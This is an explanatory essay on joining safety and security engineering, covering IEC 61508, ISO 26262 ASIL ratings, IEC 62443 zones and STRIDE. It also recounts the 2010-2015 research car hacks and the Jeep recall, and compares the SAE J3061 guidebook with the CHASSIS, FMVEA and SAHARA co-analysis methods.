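# Combining safety and security engineering: methods from cars and industrial control, and their use in frontier AI

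## Safety engineering and security engineering before they were joined

Safety engineers and security engineers both try to keep technical systems from doing harm. Safety engineers deal with accidents, such as a valve sticking or a programming error releasing a car's brakes, while security engineers deal with people who mean to break in, steal or sabotage. Earlier writers whom Karanikas (2018) reviewed distinguished the two fields by intent, assigning deliberate acts to security and unintended consequences to safety. This distinction works for most purposes, but some cases are hard to classify. For example, a technician who skips a password check to save time intends the act but not the damage.

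Safety engineering and security engineering for cars and industrial plants developed under separate standards and usually in separate departments. This worked tolerably well while an attacker needed physical access to the machine. Then manufacturers connected cars and control systems to outside networks, and an attacker could remotely cause the same dangerous states that safety engineers had spent decades working to prevent. From about 2010, the two professions had to work together. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, now face a related problem.

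### Functional safety and IEC 61508

Functional safety is the part of a system's safety that depends on electrical, electronic and software systems working correctly. For example, a light sensor that stops a factory press when a hand comes near provides functional safety. A fence around the press also makes it safer, but this isn't functional safety because the fence doesn't rely on any of those systems.

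The general standard for this work is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), whose second edition dates from 2010. The book chapter *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016* describes the standard's seven parts. Only the first three contain binding requirements, with one part on general requirements, one on hardware and systems, and one on software. Process plants such as refineries have a derived standard, IEC 61511. Railways and road vehicles have their own standards, which adapt the same process.

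That process begins with identifying hazards. IEC 61508 defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm", and harm includes damage to property and the environment as well as injury to people. Engineers estimate how bad each hazard could be and how likely it is, compare the result with the risk they are prepared to accept, and reduce the risk where it is too high. They can redesign the system to avoid the hazard, or they can add a safety function, which is meant to bring the equipment to a safe state or keep it there. The chapter's example is a chemical reactor that may overheat. Temperature sensors feed a controller, which shuts off the inflow of chemicals and opens a vent to relieve the pressure when the temperature gets too high.

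IEC 61508 uses four safety integrity levels (SILs) to grade how much the plant can rely on that controller. For a safety function in continuous use, each level corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour. *Design of Automatic Driving Safety Level and Positioning Accuracy* (2022) lists the ranges, from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ per hour at SIL 1 up to 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ at SIL 4. At SIL 3 the limit is one failure in ten million hours, or roughly 1,100 years of operation. Nobody can test one device for that long, so engineers calculate the figure from the known failure rates of its components. Software does not wear out and has no such rate, so a higher SIL for software means stricter methods of specification, coding and testing.

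### ISO 26262 and the calculation of an ASIL

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published the road-vehicle version, ISO 26262, in 2011. The first edition had ten parts. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) describes the standard's development process as following the V model. The left arm of the V runs down from the whole vehicle function through requirements and architecture to the detailed design, with the code and circuits at the bottom. The right arm runs back up through levels of testing, each of which checks the design level opposite it. Unit tests check the detailed design, and validation at the top checks the complete vehicle against its original safety goals. Production, operation and scrapping follow.

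The concept phase is at the top left. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), Part 3 of the second edition and now due for revision, divides this phase into a definition of the item (the system under study), a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), and a functional safety concept. It does not cover nominal performance, so a camera that works as designed but fails to detect a cyclist falls under other standards.

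In the HARA, engineers pair each malfunction with a driving situation and rate the pair for severity, exposure and controllability. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure, the probability of being in that situation, runs from E0 (incredible) to E4 (high probability). Controllability runs from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult to control or uncontrollable). Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* points out that controllability concerns the driver's ability to avoid the harm, not that of the car's electronics. Together, the three ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A (lowest) to D (highest).

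ISO 26262 gives the result in a table, but you can also find it by adding the three class numbers, as *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) explains. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. If the sum is 6 or less, or any class number is zero, the hazard is labelled QM, for quality management, and ordinary good engineering practice is enough.

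Suppose a fault in the electronic accelerator makes a car surge forward in town while a pedestrian is crossing. *SAFARI* (2026), a benchmark for automated hazard analysis, includes simple rating rules that are adequate for a first pass. They rate any hazard to a pedestrian or cyclist as S3 and any urban road as E4. C3 is reasonable because the driver has almost no time to react. The sum is 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, so the hazard is ASIL D. If the same fault occurs in a car park, which the *SAFARI* rules rate as E3, the sum falls to 9 and the hazard is ASIL C. If most drivers there could brake in time, controllability falls to C2 and the hazard is ASIL B. If nearly all of them could, controllability is C1 and the hazard is ASIL A.

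For hazards of severity S3 the full table, which *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) reproduces, looks like this:

| | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | QM | QM | A |
| E2 | QM | A | B |
| E3 | A | B | C |
| E4 | B | C | D |

The three severities give 36 combinations without a zero, of which half are QM and only one is D. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) lists typical ratings of ASIL D for an airbag that fires for no reason and for some kinds of unwanted braking, acceleration and steering, B for brake light failure, and A for the loss of both rear lights.

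The team then writes a safety goal for each hazard that received an ASIL. Here, the goal is that the car must not accelerate without a command from the driver. Every requirement derived from a goal inherits its ASIL, which determines how strongly the standard recommends particular methods. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* gives the example that a design at ASIL C should degrade gracefully when something fails, and a design at ASIL D should also have an independent parallel system.

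The addition is less exact than it looks. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) mainly criticizes exposure, which analysts can read either as how often a situation occurs or as the share of operating time it takes up. Reversing out of a parking space happens on many trips but lasts only a few seconds, so the two readings may well give different classes, and a difference of one class changes the ASIL by one grade. *SAFARI* provides some indirect evidence that exposure is the hardest of the three to classify. Its simple rules beat 12 of 18 language-model configurations on severity and 13 on controllability, but lost to all 18 on exposure. The American engineering society SAE publishes worked guidance, *Considerations for ISO 26262 ASIL Hazard Classification* (2023), but it covers only collisions caused by motion-control faults.

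ASILs also correspond only roughly to SILs. *Design of Automatic Driving Safety Level and Positioning Accuracy* matches ASIL D with SIL 3 and gives no automotive equivalent for SIL 4. Electronic Design calls the SIL one-dimensional because it expresses only a probability of failure. That fairly describes the level itself, although severity is part of the risk analysis that comes before it.

### Assets, attackers and zones

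A security analysis starts from assets, the things worth protecting: a cryptographic key, a customer's location data, the commands on a car's internal network. The analyst then considers who might attack them, with what skill and equipment, and by what route. (The automotive form of this work, threat analysis and risk assessment or TARA, came later.)

STRIDE is a widely used checklist that two Microsoft engineers devised in 1999. Its letters stand for six classes of threat. Spoofing is pretending to be someone or something else, for instance when a false sensor reports under the name of a real one. Tampering is changing data or code without permission. Repudiation is denying an action that nobody can prove afterwards. Information disclosure is a leak, and denial of service makes a system unavailable, for example by flooding its network with messages. Elevation of privilege is gaining rights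 the attacker should not have, as when someone gets from a car's music player to its brake controller. The analyst considers which of the six could apply to each component and data flow in a design.

The main security standard for industrial control is the IEC 62443 series. Its documents fall into four groups: general concepts; policies and procedures for the organisations involved; requirements for whole systems; and requirements for components and their development. Its central idea is to divide a plant into zones, which are groups of equipment with the same security needs, and to control the communication paths between them, which are called conduits. The office computers might form one zone, the process controllers another and the emergency shutdown system a third, with a firewall on each conduit.

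Each zone gets a target security level from 1 to 4, defined by the kind of attacker it should withstand. Level 1 protects against casual or accidental violations. Level 2 protects against deliberate attacks that use simple means and general skills. Level 3 assumes sophisticated means and knowledge of industrial control systems, and level 4 adds extensive resources and high motivation. The series separates the target level from the level a component is capable of and the level the finished installation achieves, because a good component protects very little if it is installed carelessly.

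### Why the methods did not meet

The fields did borrow from each other. Safety engineers have drawn fault trees since the early 1960s. A fault tree starts from an unwanted event and works down through AND and OR gates to the basic failures that can cause it. In the 1990s security engineers adapted the form, replacing failures with attack steps. *Cross-fertilization between safety and security engineering* (2013), by Piètre-Cambacédès and Bouissou, reviews such borrowing and has 201 references.

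The arithmetic in fault trees and attack trees, however, is different. *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis* (Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2021) compares the two at an OR gate, where either of two causes is enough. In a fault tree, every extra way of failing adds to the total because components fail without regard to one another. If the causes are independent and have probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2, the event has a probability of 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.28. In an attack tree, the gate takes the larger value, 0.2, because an attacker picks the option most likely to succeed.

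Attackers also adapt, which undermines redundancy, the safety engineer's favourite remedy. Two independent channels that each fail once in a thousand demands will fail together once in a million. But if both run the same software, an attacker can use a single flaw to get into both. ISO 26262 allows engineers to split a high ASIL between two subsystems with lower ASILs if the subsystems are independent, but an intruder on a shared network can remove that independence. Nigam, Pretschner and Ruess (2018), in *Model-Based Safety and Security Engineering*, go further and argue that safety calculations based on fault probabilities stop making sense once attacks are considered, because the probability of an attack is of a different order. Their argument is a reason not to add an attack frequency to a SIL calculation, but it does not rule out cruder rankings of how hard an attack would be.

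Safety evidence also tends to stay valid longer than security evidence. The failure rate of a relay changes little from year to year, and old accident records remain useful. A security assessment can become worthless within a day if someone publishes a flaw in a software library that the product contains. The security engineer then wants to install a patch immediately, but the safety engineer has evidence only for the tested version, and in a plant the update may also mean stopping production.

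The two fields also differed in vocabulary. German has one word, *Sicherheit*, for both safety and security. English has two, but this helps little because the fields use other terms in different ways. Safety engineers use "integrity" for the degree to which a safety function can be relied on, while security engineers use it to mean that nobody has improperly altered the data. SIL 4 and security level 4 sound similar, but the first is defined by a failure rate and the second by a type of attacker. Committees later argued over such terms at length, notably in the dispute about the industrial guidance document IEC TR 63069.

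The safety standards of the period did little to bring security into safety engineering. According to *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016*, the scope of IEC 61508 expressly excludes requirements for security policies and services. If the hazard analysis finds that malicious action is reasonably foreseeable, the standard recommends a security threat analysis but does not require one. The part on hardware has no clause on security. Yet in the reactor example, an intruder could hurt people by letting in more chemicals, by causing overheating far more often than the safety analysis assumed, or by falsifying the temperature readings so that the shutdown never starts. IEC 61511 did not require a security risk assessment of such shutdown systems until its 2016 edition.

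Nigam and colleagues report that when safety and security were engineered separately, security engineers in ordinary projects specified protective mechanisms without considering their effect on safety. For example, a mechanism could add a longer delay than the safety argument allowed. Safety and security engineers compared results so late that few ways of resolving a conflict remained.

### Four relations between requirements

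To discuss such conflicts, engineers needed names for the ways safety and security requirements can affect each other. *Modeling safety and security interdependencies with BDMP* (Piètre-Cambacédès and Bouissou, 2010) supplied four, which later surveys adopted.

The first is conditional dependency, where one property holds only if the other does. A smoke alarm protects a building only as long as nobody can switch it off unnoticed. *Cybersecurity and Safety Co-Engineering of Cyberphysical Systems* (Kavallieratos, Katsikas and Gkioulos, 2020) gives an industrial example, in which altered sensor data keep a safety system from acting. It adds that security can also depend on safety, because an unmanaged disaster weakens an organisation's defences and invites opportunists.

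Reinforcement means that one measure serves both safety and security. A log of events in a building, for example, helps to catch intruders and explain accidents. In a more technical example from Nigam and colleagues, control systems attach a checksum to each message to detect accidental corruption. A message authentication code, which the sender computes with a secret key, detects both accidental corruption and deliberate changes, so a system that uses one no longer needs the checksum.

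In antagonism, safety and security requirements conflict. The standard example is a door that must open in a fire but stay shut against burglars. An airliner's locked cockpit door poses the same difficulty. There is also a story about a luxury car that unlocked its doors when it rolled over so that the occupants could get out. The car detected a rollover by the weight on its roof, and thieves found they could unlock it by jumping on top.

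Safety and security are independent when neither affects the other. A handrail, for example, makes a staircase safer but neither helps nor hinders a burglar. Recording this independence stops a safety or security team from assuming that the other team's analysis has already covered a risk.

Classifying a problem under one of these four names does not solve it. Kolb and colleagues examined 14 modelling techniques that cover both failures and attacks, and found that none had introduced new constructs for the interactions themselves. The relation between two requirements can also change with the design. For example, the fire exit in many public buildings has a push bar that opens the door from the inside, while the door stays locked from the street. A thief already inside can still leave that way, so some owners add an alarm.

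## Remote car hacking, 2010 to 2015, and the writing of SAE J3061

By 2010 computers carried out most of what a driver asked a car to do. Checkoway, McCoy and colleagues, in *Comprehensive Experimental Analyses of Automotive Attack Surfaces*, cite an estimate that a luxury car contains up to 70 electronic control units (ECUs), small computers that run functions such as the engine, the brakes or the door locks. ECUs exchange messages over shared internal networks, which lets a car tighten the seat belts when its sensors predict a crash. Sharing a network also gives each ECU at least indirect access to all the others on it, and the most common type of network, the Controller Area Network, has no built-in way to verify a message's sender.

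This was tolerable on the assumption that an intruder could not operate the brakes or steering and would have to be at the car to try. Between 2010 and 2015, two research teams disproved both parts of that assumption. They showed first that an intruder could operate the brakes, then that physical access was unnecessary, and finally that an intruder could operate the steering.

### Brakes in 2010, control from a distance in 2011

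In May 2010, Karl Koscher and colleagues from the University of Washington and the University of California San Diego presented the first result (UC San Diego Jacobs School of Engineering, *Experimental Security Analysis of a Modern Automobile*, 2010). Earlier researchers had sent false messages to single components in a laboratory, but this team worked on a complete car. They plugged a computer into its diagnostic port, the socket that US law requires and that mechanics use to read fault codes. Wright's *Hacking Cars* (2011) reports that they could stop the engine, lock the doors and disable the brakes. They could also apply or release individual brakes whatever the driver did with the pedal.

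Critics pointed out that someone who can get into a car to plug in a computer can also cut the brake lines. The team accepted this, and most of its members spent the following year studying how an attacker could gain access. In 2011 Checkoway and colleagues reported that they had taken control of a moderately priced sedan without touching it. They got in through a mechanic's diagnostic equipment, the CD player, Bluetooth and the car's own cellular connection, which works at any distance.

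The researchers then chose mostly harmless demonstrations. A single command made the audio systems chime in two cars more than 1,000 miles apart. In a test of theft, the researchers remotely unlocked the car and started it so that an unskilled accomplice could drive off. He drove only a little way forward and back, to avoid breaking the steering lock. They could also track the car and record conversations inside it. The case for remote braking was therefore a sound inference, though less vivid than a car stopping on the road. It combined two results: access to the internal network was enough to control the brakes (2010), and an attacker could get that access from far away (2011).

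The researchers told the industry and the government what they had found, and wrote that manufacturers had fixed many of the flaws or soon would. According to the *FAQ* of CAESS, the two universities' joint research centre, they had prepared an earlier version of the paper for a National Academy of Sciences committee on unintended acceleration, in which cars speed up without a command. So by March 2011, a committee working on a classic safety problem was hearing from security researchers.

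Checkoway and colleagues also noticed that nearly all the flaws lay where code from one organisation met code from another. Manufacturers bought finished components to a specification, often without seeing the source code, and then connected them. Each supplier could test its own part, but hardly anyone could examine the connections between parts.

Few people thought that ordinary drivers were in much danger yet. Checkoway and colleagues knew of no real attacks and considered theft and eavesdropping more plausible motives than mass sabotage. Wenyuan Xu's team at the University of South Carolina had used false radio signals to switch on a car's tyre-pressure warning. She told Wright that the threat was probably limited, since each of her tracking tools cost $1,500 to make. She thought the industry was doing too little, but Tadayoshi Kohno, one of the leaders of the 2010 and 2011 work, said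 that some major companies were working very hard on the problem.

### Steering in 2013

Checkoway and colleagues had called steering and the parking brake "the last holdouts" against computer control, but steering soon came under computer control too. Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek, two security researchers, bought a 2010 Toyota Prius and a 2010 Ford Escape with a grant from DARPA, the US military's research agency (KALW, 2013). Both cars had parking assist, which uses a motor to turn the steering wheel and guide the car into a space. Because a computer controls that motor, false messages can turn the wheel at other times too.

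In *Adventures in Automotive Networks and Control Units*, a white paper first published in July 2013, Valasek and Miller (2014) claim they could control steering, braking, acceleration and the dashboard displays "in some circumstances". They needed a laptop in the car, connected by cable to the diagnostic port. Scientific American's *Fact or Fiction?* lists sudden braking at high speed and steering into oncoming traffic among the possible effects.

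Miller and Valasek's 2013 work again required someone inside the car, and was in that respect a step back. They took remote entry as proven and studied how much an intruder could do after it. They also published their data and tools so that others could repeat the work, whereas the university team had released no code and had not named its car.

### The Jeep Cherokee and the recall

In July 2015 Miller and Valasek remotely hacked a Jeep Cherokee while a journalist was driving it. *Remotely Hacking a Car While It's Driving* (Schneier, 2015) reproduces part of the journalist's account. The Jeep lost drive on Interstate 64, and he narrowly avoided a truck before rolling down an exit ramp and restarting the car. Later, at low speed in an empty lot, the researchers cut the brakes, and the Jeep slid into a ditch while he pumped the pedal. They could also kill the engine or brake abruptly, but they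 could turn the steering wheel only when the car was in reverse. Later summaries tend to omit this limit. The engineering magazine Tech Briefs, for example, lists steering alongside brakes and transmission without qualification.

Fiat Chrysler had known about the weakness for eighteen months. According to a chronology that its American company, FCA US (2015), submitted to the regulator, an outside firm testing the system's defences found in January 2014 that the radio would accept commands from unknown senders. The supplier began work on a repair at once, and new model-year 2015 cars had the main improvements from July 2014. Owners of 2013 and 2014 models had to wait until 16 July 2015 for a software update. eWeek's *Fiat Chrysler Recalling 1.4 Million Autos Over Remote Hacking Fears* reports that they had to download it themselves or take the car to a dealer.

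The researchers' report reached the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety, on 20 July. The next day NHTSA asked for a safety recall. By 23 July the cellular provider had blocked the long-range route into the cars, and the company had agreed to recall about 1.4 million vehicles. Matthews (2015), in *Jeep Hack*, repeated a newspaper report that the company had acted under government pressure, which is consistent with the company's own dates.

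Fiat Chrysler recorded no accidents, complaints or break-ins outside research. It decided that the weakness was not a safety defect in the legal sense and described the recall as a precaution. NHTSA rejected that view in its reply, *Radio Software Security Vulnerabilities* (2015), and wrote that an attack could increase the risk of a crash. It treated an opening for attackers as a matter for safety law, even though no part had broken and nobody had been hurt. NHTSA filed the recall under "radio/tape deck/CD", where few safety engineers would have looked for a problem that could disable the brakes.

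NHTSA's *Software security vulnerability* (2015) opened a follow-up inquiry into whether the repair worked and whether other vehicles used similar radios. Fiat Chrysler mailed owners a USB drive with the update, but the repair spread slowly. According to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017), the share of vehicles reported as repaired was 38 per cent in October 2015, 68 per cent in January 2016 and almost 99 per cent in July 2017. The provider's block was in place within days and required nothing from owners, but NHTSA warned that it might not cover every vehicle and did not close other ways in.

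Opinion in the industry had moved by the following spring. In 2010, the usual objection had been that an attacker would need to sit in the car. In GAO's *Vehicle Cybersecurity* (2016), a report by the US Congress's auditors, 23 of the 32 industry stakeholders interviewed agreed that wireless attacks would pose the largest risk to passengers. The report also urged the Department of Transportation to define its role in responding to a real attack.

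### Did the Jeep hack produce J3061?

In January 2016, six months after the recall, SAE published J3061, a guidebook on vehicle cybersecurity. SAE's own statements show that the Jeep hack did not cause the guidebook, though the timing suggests it did and people often say so.

The J3061 guidebook was close to finished about half a year before the drive in the hacked Jeep. *SAE Committee Busy Developing Standards to Confront the Cybersecurity Threat*, an undated article in SAE's trade press by Mobility Engineering Technology, quotes comments that SAE sent to NHTSA in answer to a consultation registered in 2014. In them, SAE described J3061 as "nearing completion" and expected to publish it in 2015. The article also mentions an announcement of 22 December, which must be December 2014 if publication in 2015 was still ahead.

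It is less clear when the work began. The article names the group that wrote the guidebook, the Automotive Security Guidelines and Risk Development Task Force, but gives no starting date. In November 2011, Wright wrote that scientists from universities and industrial laboratories had recently formed an "Embedded Vehicle Safety Committee" to set security standards for cars. This may not be the same committee as SAE's Vehicle Electrical System Security Committee, to which the task force belonged, because the names differ. Wright's report still shows that people were trying to write such standards almost four years before the Jeep demonstration.

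The experiments of 2010 to 2013 are more likely to have prompted the guidebook, since they came early enough. However, SAE mentioned none of them in the rationale it published with the guidebook, where its only stated aim was to provide a process, principles and information on tools. The Jeep hack may have affected the final months of work, and it certainly affected how people received the guidebook, since it was what the audience of an SAE webinar wanted to ask about.

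### The guidebook's process

NHTSA's consultation had asked whether engineers could handle security within modified versions of the existing safety standards or needed a separate process for it. SAE answered that security differs fundamentally from safety, both because attacks are deliberate and because security also covers loss of privacy, extortion and car theft, which safety engineers have no reason to study. But SAE considered the two processes similar enough to run side by side, and it based the security process in J3061 on the framework of ISO 26262.

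SAE International's *Cybersecurity Guidebook for Cyber-Physical Vehicle Systems* (2016) covers a vehicle from the concept phase through production, operation and service to decommissioning. Engineers who know ISO 26262 will recognise most of the stages. The guidebook uses a threat analysis (TARA) where ISO 26262 uses a hazard analysis (HARA), and engineers again give the most attention to the most dangerous problems.

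The ratings differ more than the stages do. The HARA's exposure rating is of little use for assessing an attack, because an attacker can wait for a driving situation that suits him. David Ward of the engineering firm Horiba MIRA, quoted in Mobility Engineering Technology's *SAE Security Guideline Set to Provide Structure for Connected Vehicles*, says analysts should look instead at how much skill an attack takes and whether it needs detailed inside knowledge or only widely known information.

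The guidebook offers more than one rating scheme, including one from the European research project EVITA. The EVITA scheme uses one risk graph for threats to privacy, money and operation and another for threats to safety, which are also rated for controllability, as in the HARA. A stolen password and a sudden loss of braking therefore go through the same process, but what the driver can still do affects the rating only for the loss of braking.

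ANSI, the American National Standards Institute, explains in its introduction to the guidebook that engineers should consider the full process after assessing potential threats. This short initial assessment is meant to find the systems through which an attacker could endanger people, so that engineers can do the longer analysis where it is needed.

The Jeep's radio shows why a HARA is not enough on its own. A HARA starts from malfunctions, and a radio that goes silent or plays too loudly rarely hurts anyone, so its hazards would probably be rated QM. A threat screening starts from what an intruder could reach, so it would immediately flag a radio with a cellular connection and a path to the car's control systems.

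J3061 also covers more of what happens after a car is sold. Lisa Boran of Ford, who helped write it, said that a company should have an incident plan so that everyone knows whom to inform, and should think about what happens when a car changes owners. The guidebook includes a sample checklist for handling incidents.

J3061 is a "recommended practice", so following it was voluntary. Barbara Czerny of the supplier ZF TRW, another author, described it as goal-based, meaning that companies could adapt it to their own needs. Speakers at the webinar were wary of certification, which they thought would encourage people to tick boxes in a field that keeps changing.

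### Separate or integrated

SAE let each company decide how closely to integrate its safety and security work. A company can run the two processes in parallel, with planned points at which the teams exchange results, or run a single integrated process. SAE's comments to NHTSA list both options without recommending either. They don't discuss the drawbacks, but the main ones follow from how each option works.

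With separate processes, two teams describe the same system and must update two sets of documents whenever the design changes. The greater danger is that the late conflicts Nigam and colleagues described can still arise between communication points. If the security team adds a cryptographic check to every brake command shortly after a meeting, the safety team keeps using the old delay to calculate stopping distances until the next meeting. More meetings reduce this risk but take up the time of people who are usually in short supply.

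In return, the company's engineers can each keep to their own specialty. Security engineers can reopen their analysis when someone publishes a new attack, and safety engineers need to join in only if the change affects them. The security engineers can also deal with privacy and theft without taking the safety team through every detail.

An integrated process reveals conflicts sooner, because the same people consider the delay and the cryptographic check together. The company also needs only one description of the system. But such people are hard to find, because few engineers are trained in both safety and security. According to SAE's comments, a durability tester knows in advance which events cause trouble, while a security tester has to think like an attacker and look for weaknesses that nobody has listed.

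Integration also means rewriting a safety process that already works, and the webinar speakers warned that new security work must not make existing processes less effective. Once the safety and security analyses are combined, any new threat may force the team to reopen documents that the safety approval depends on.

A manufacturer with a large, established safety department therefore has good reasons to choose separate processes and put effort into early and frequent communication points between them. Integration looks more practical for a small team starting from nothing. In either case, the company needs a sound process to build on. Ward cautioned that anything built on a poor quality process will be unreliable too.

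### Reception and later status

Tech Briefs printed one question from the webinar, in which a reader asked whether the industry could have avoided the recent hacks by using J3061. Czerny said no, because nobody can guarantee complete security, but she said a structured process makes a successful attack less likely and directs effort to the worst risks. Boran added that thieves would probably move on to an easier target.

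Fiat Chrysler's chronology suggests a more specific answer than Czerny's candid one. A screening at the concept stage might well have caught the radio's open connection, but testers did find it in January 2014, and the repair then failed to reach cars already on the road. Better design work does little for those cars. They depended on what happened after production, and a recommended practice can advise a company to plan for incidents at that stage but cannot make it pay for the repair.

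American regulators took up the guidebook quickly, but only as advice. SAE presented it at an NHTSA meeting on 19 January 2016, according to SAE International's *Ground Vehicle Standards Newsletter* (2016). NHTSA issued its own guidance that October. The agency's *U.S. DOT issues Federal guidance to the automotive industry* cites J3061 as an earlier step and suggests that organisations adopt all applicable industry practices.

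In August 2021 SAE and ISO jointly published J3061's successor, the standard ISO/SAE 21434. Mobility Engineering Technology's *SAE and ISO Publish Joint Automotive Cybersecurity Standard* describes it as building on J3061. On 15 December 2021 SAE changed J3061's status to "stabilized", which means that it stays available but SAE no longer regularly reviews it to keep it current. The catalogue entry, SAE International's *Cybersecurity Guidebook for Cyber-Physical Vehicle Systems* (2021), gives no reason for the change, but the publication of the new standard about four months earlier is the obvious one. The committee behind J3061 has since rewritten its charter and now works on training material and possible additions for ISO/SAE 21434.

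## Hazard analyses extended to cover attacks: SAHARA, FMVEA and CHASSIS, 2012 to 2015

J3061 gave companies a process but left the choice of analysis method to them. By the time it appeared, European researchers had already published several methods for co-analysis, which covers both hazards and threats in one analysis or two linked ones. Of these, CHASSIS (2012), FMVEA (2014) and SAHARA (2015) recur in the later literature. All three build on ways of working that safety engineers already knew. The analyst starts from what people do with the system in CHASSIS, from the system's components in FMVEA, and from the hazards of a complete vehicle function in SAHARA.

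An electric car's battery management system is a convenient example for comparing the three methods. It measures the voltage and temperature of the battery's cells, signals the charger when to stop, and can disconnect the battery. If the measurements are wrong, the cells may overcharge, overheat and catch fire. A broken sensor can cause this, and so can someone who breaks into a public charging station and sends the car false readings over the charging cable's data line. All ratings in the example are illustrative.

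### CHASSIS: guidewords and misuse cases

CHASSIS borrows from the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, which dates from the 1970s and is common in the process industries. A HAZOP team takes the parameters of a process, such as flow or temperature, and combines each with guidewords such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse". "Reverse flow" might mean that a pump has stopped and chemicals are running back into the supply tank. The team then discusses the possible causes and consequences of each deviation. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) attributes the technique's success to its simplicity and to the ability to use it at the very start of development. But the number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable (ten parameters and seven guidewords already require 70 discussions), and the result depends heavily on who is on the team.

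Raspotnig and two colleagues published CHASSIS (Combined Harm Assessment of Safety and Security for Information Systems) in 2012. Software often has no flow or pressure to vary, so they applied the guidewords to use cases, which are short descriptions of what somebody does with a system. Torkildson, Li and colleagues set out the process as eight steps in three stages in *Empirical studies of methods for safety and security co-analysis of autonomous boat* (2018).

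In the first stage (steps 1 to 3), analysts describe normal operation by drawing use cases and then sequence diagrams, which show the messages between people and components in order. For the electric car, a use case might be "driver charges the car at a public station". The sequence diagram would show the driver plugging in, the car and the station agreeing on a current, and the car reporting its cell temperatures until the battery is full.

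In the second stage, the analysts apply the guidewords to each use case and draw the results as misuse cases (step 4). For example, "more" leads them to consider charging that continues past the limit, and "before" a current that starts before the plug has locked. The wrongdoer in a misuse case is a faulty system for safety and an attacker for security. The analysts describe each misuse case in a text template (step 5) and draw how it unfolds (step 6), using a failure sequence diagram for a fault and a misuse sequence diagram for an attack. In the last stage, they collect everything in HAZOP tables (step 7) and write the safety and security requirements (step 8).

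Chockalingam, Hadžiosmanović and colleagues (2017), in *Integrated Safety and Security Risk Assessment Methods*, add that the teams discuss trade-offs where measures conflict. For example, the safety engineers might want the car to immediately obey a command to stop charging from any sender, while the security engineers might object that a vandal could then keep a whole street of cars from charging. CHASSIS derives both requirements from the same use case, so the engineers have a good chance of noticing the conflict before anyone builds either measure.

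### FMVEA: threat modes in a failure table

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works from the bottom up, the opposite direction from a fault tree. The analyst starts with a single function or component, lists the ways it can fail, and traces each failure's effect on the whole system. Nigam and colleagues describe the usual table, which has columns for the function, failure mode, effect and cause, and for ratings of severity, occurrence (how likely the failure is) and detection. Multiplying the three ratings gives a risk priority number, so ratings of 8, 3 and 5 give 120. Engineers deal with the failures with the highest numbers first.

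Christoph Schmittner and colleagues added attacks to this table in 2014 with failure mode, vulnerabilities and effects analysis (FMVEA). The analyst lists threat modes, taken from the six STRIDE classes, alongside each component's failure modes, and gives every mode an effect and a severity. Where an FMEA lists only the cause of a failure, the analyst also records the vulnerabilities that could let an attacker in and the people who might exploit them.

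Since no failure statistics exist for attackers, Schmittner and colleagues built the attack probability from four ratings. Chockalingam and colleagues give the formula:

attack probability = (motivation + capabilities) + (reachability + unusualness)

The first pair describes the attacker and the second pair the system. The name "unusualness" is confusing, because a common system that anyone can buy and take apart has to score higher than a rare one for the sum to make sense. The risk number is the severity multiplied by this probability.

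Suppose the team rates everything from 1 to 3, so that the attack probability runs from 4 to 12. For false temperature readings it chooses 2 for motivation, 2 for capabilities, 1 for reachability (the readings travel on an internal network) and 2 for unusualness, which makes 7. With a severity of 3, the risk number is 21. The two entries for this component might look like this:

| | Failure | Threat |
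|---|---|---|
| Component | Cell temperature input | Cell temperature input |
| Mode | Reading freezes at 25 °C | Intruder sends false readings (spoofing) |
| Effect | Cells overheat while charging | Cells overheat while charging |
| Cause or vulnerability | Broken sensor connection | Messages carry no proof of their sender |
| Severity | 3 | 3 |
| Probability | 5 | 7 |
| Risk number | 15 | 21 |

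The engineers see at a glance that two different causes lead to the same fire. To rank the two entries together, they have to score failures on the same scale as attacks, from 4 to 12. The resulting ranking is crude, and less reliable than the layout suggests, because a 7 for an attack and a 7 for a failure do not describe equally likely events.

Another problem with adding the scores is that it gives remote access little weight. If an intruder could reach the readings over the internet, reachability would rise from 1 to 3, the sum from 7 to 9 and the risk number from 21 to 27. The risk number is therefore less than a third higher for an attacker on another continent than for one who has to open up the car. The car-hacking debate of 2010 and 2011 was about the difference between these two kinds of attacker, and most people in it thought the difference mattered much more.

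Researchers have nevertheless applied the method beyond cars, perhaps because so many engineers can already fill in an FMEA table. Bolbot and colleagues adapted it to study attacks on a dual-fuel engine in an inland waterway ship.

### SAHARA: STRIDE beside a HARA

Macher, Sporer and colleagues (2015), in *SAHARA*, started from the hazard analysis (HARA) that ISO 26262 already required of car makers. The authors came from Graz University of Technology and the Austrian engineering company AVL List, and the name stands for security-aware hazard analysis and risk assessment. Chockalingam and colleagues break the method into five steps:

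1. The safety team carries out an ordinary HARA, with an ASIL, a safety goal and a safe state for each hazard.
2. The analysts use STRIDE to model the ways into the system.
3. They rate each threat for the resources an attacker needs (R), the know-how an attacker needs (K) and the criticality of the threat (T).
4. From R, K and T they determine a security level, abbreviated SecL.
5. They pass every threat with a criticality above 2 to the safety analysis, because it may violate a safety goal.

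R and K play the role that exposure plays in the HARA, in line with David Ward's advice on J3061. The security level is highest for a serious threat that needs little equipment or expertise. Macher and colleagues intended this level to determine how many countermeasures a threat warrants. Despite the similar name, it has no fixed relation to the security levels of IEC 62443.

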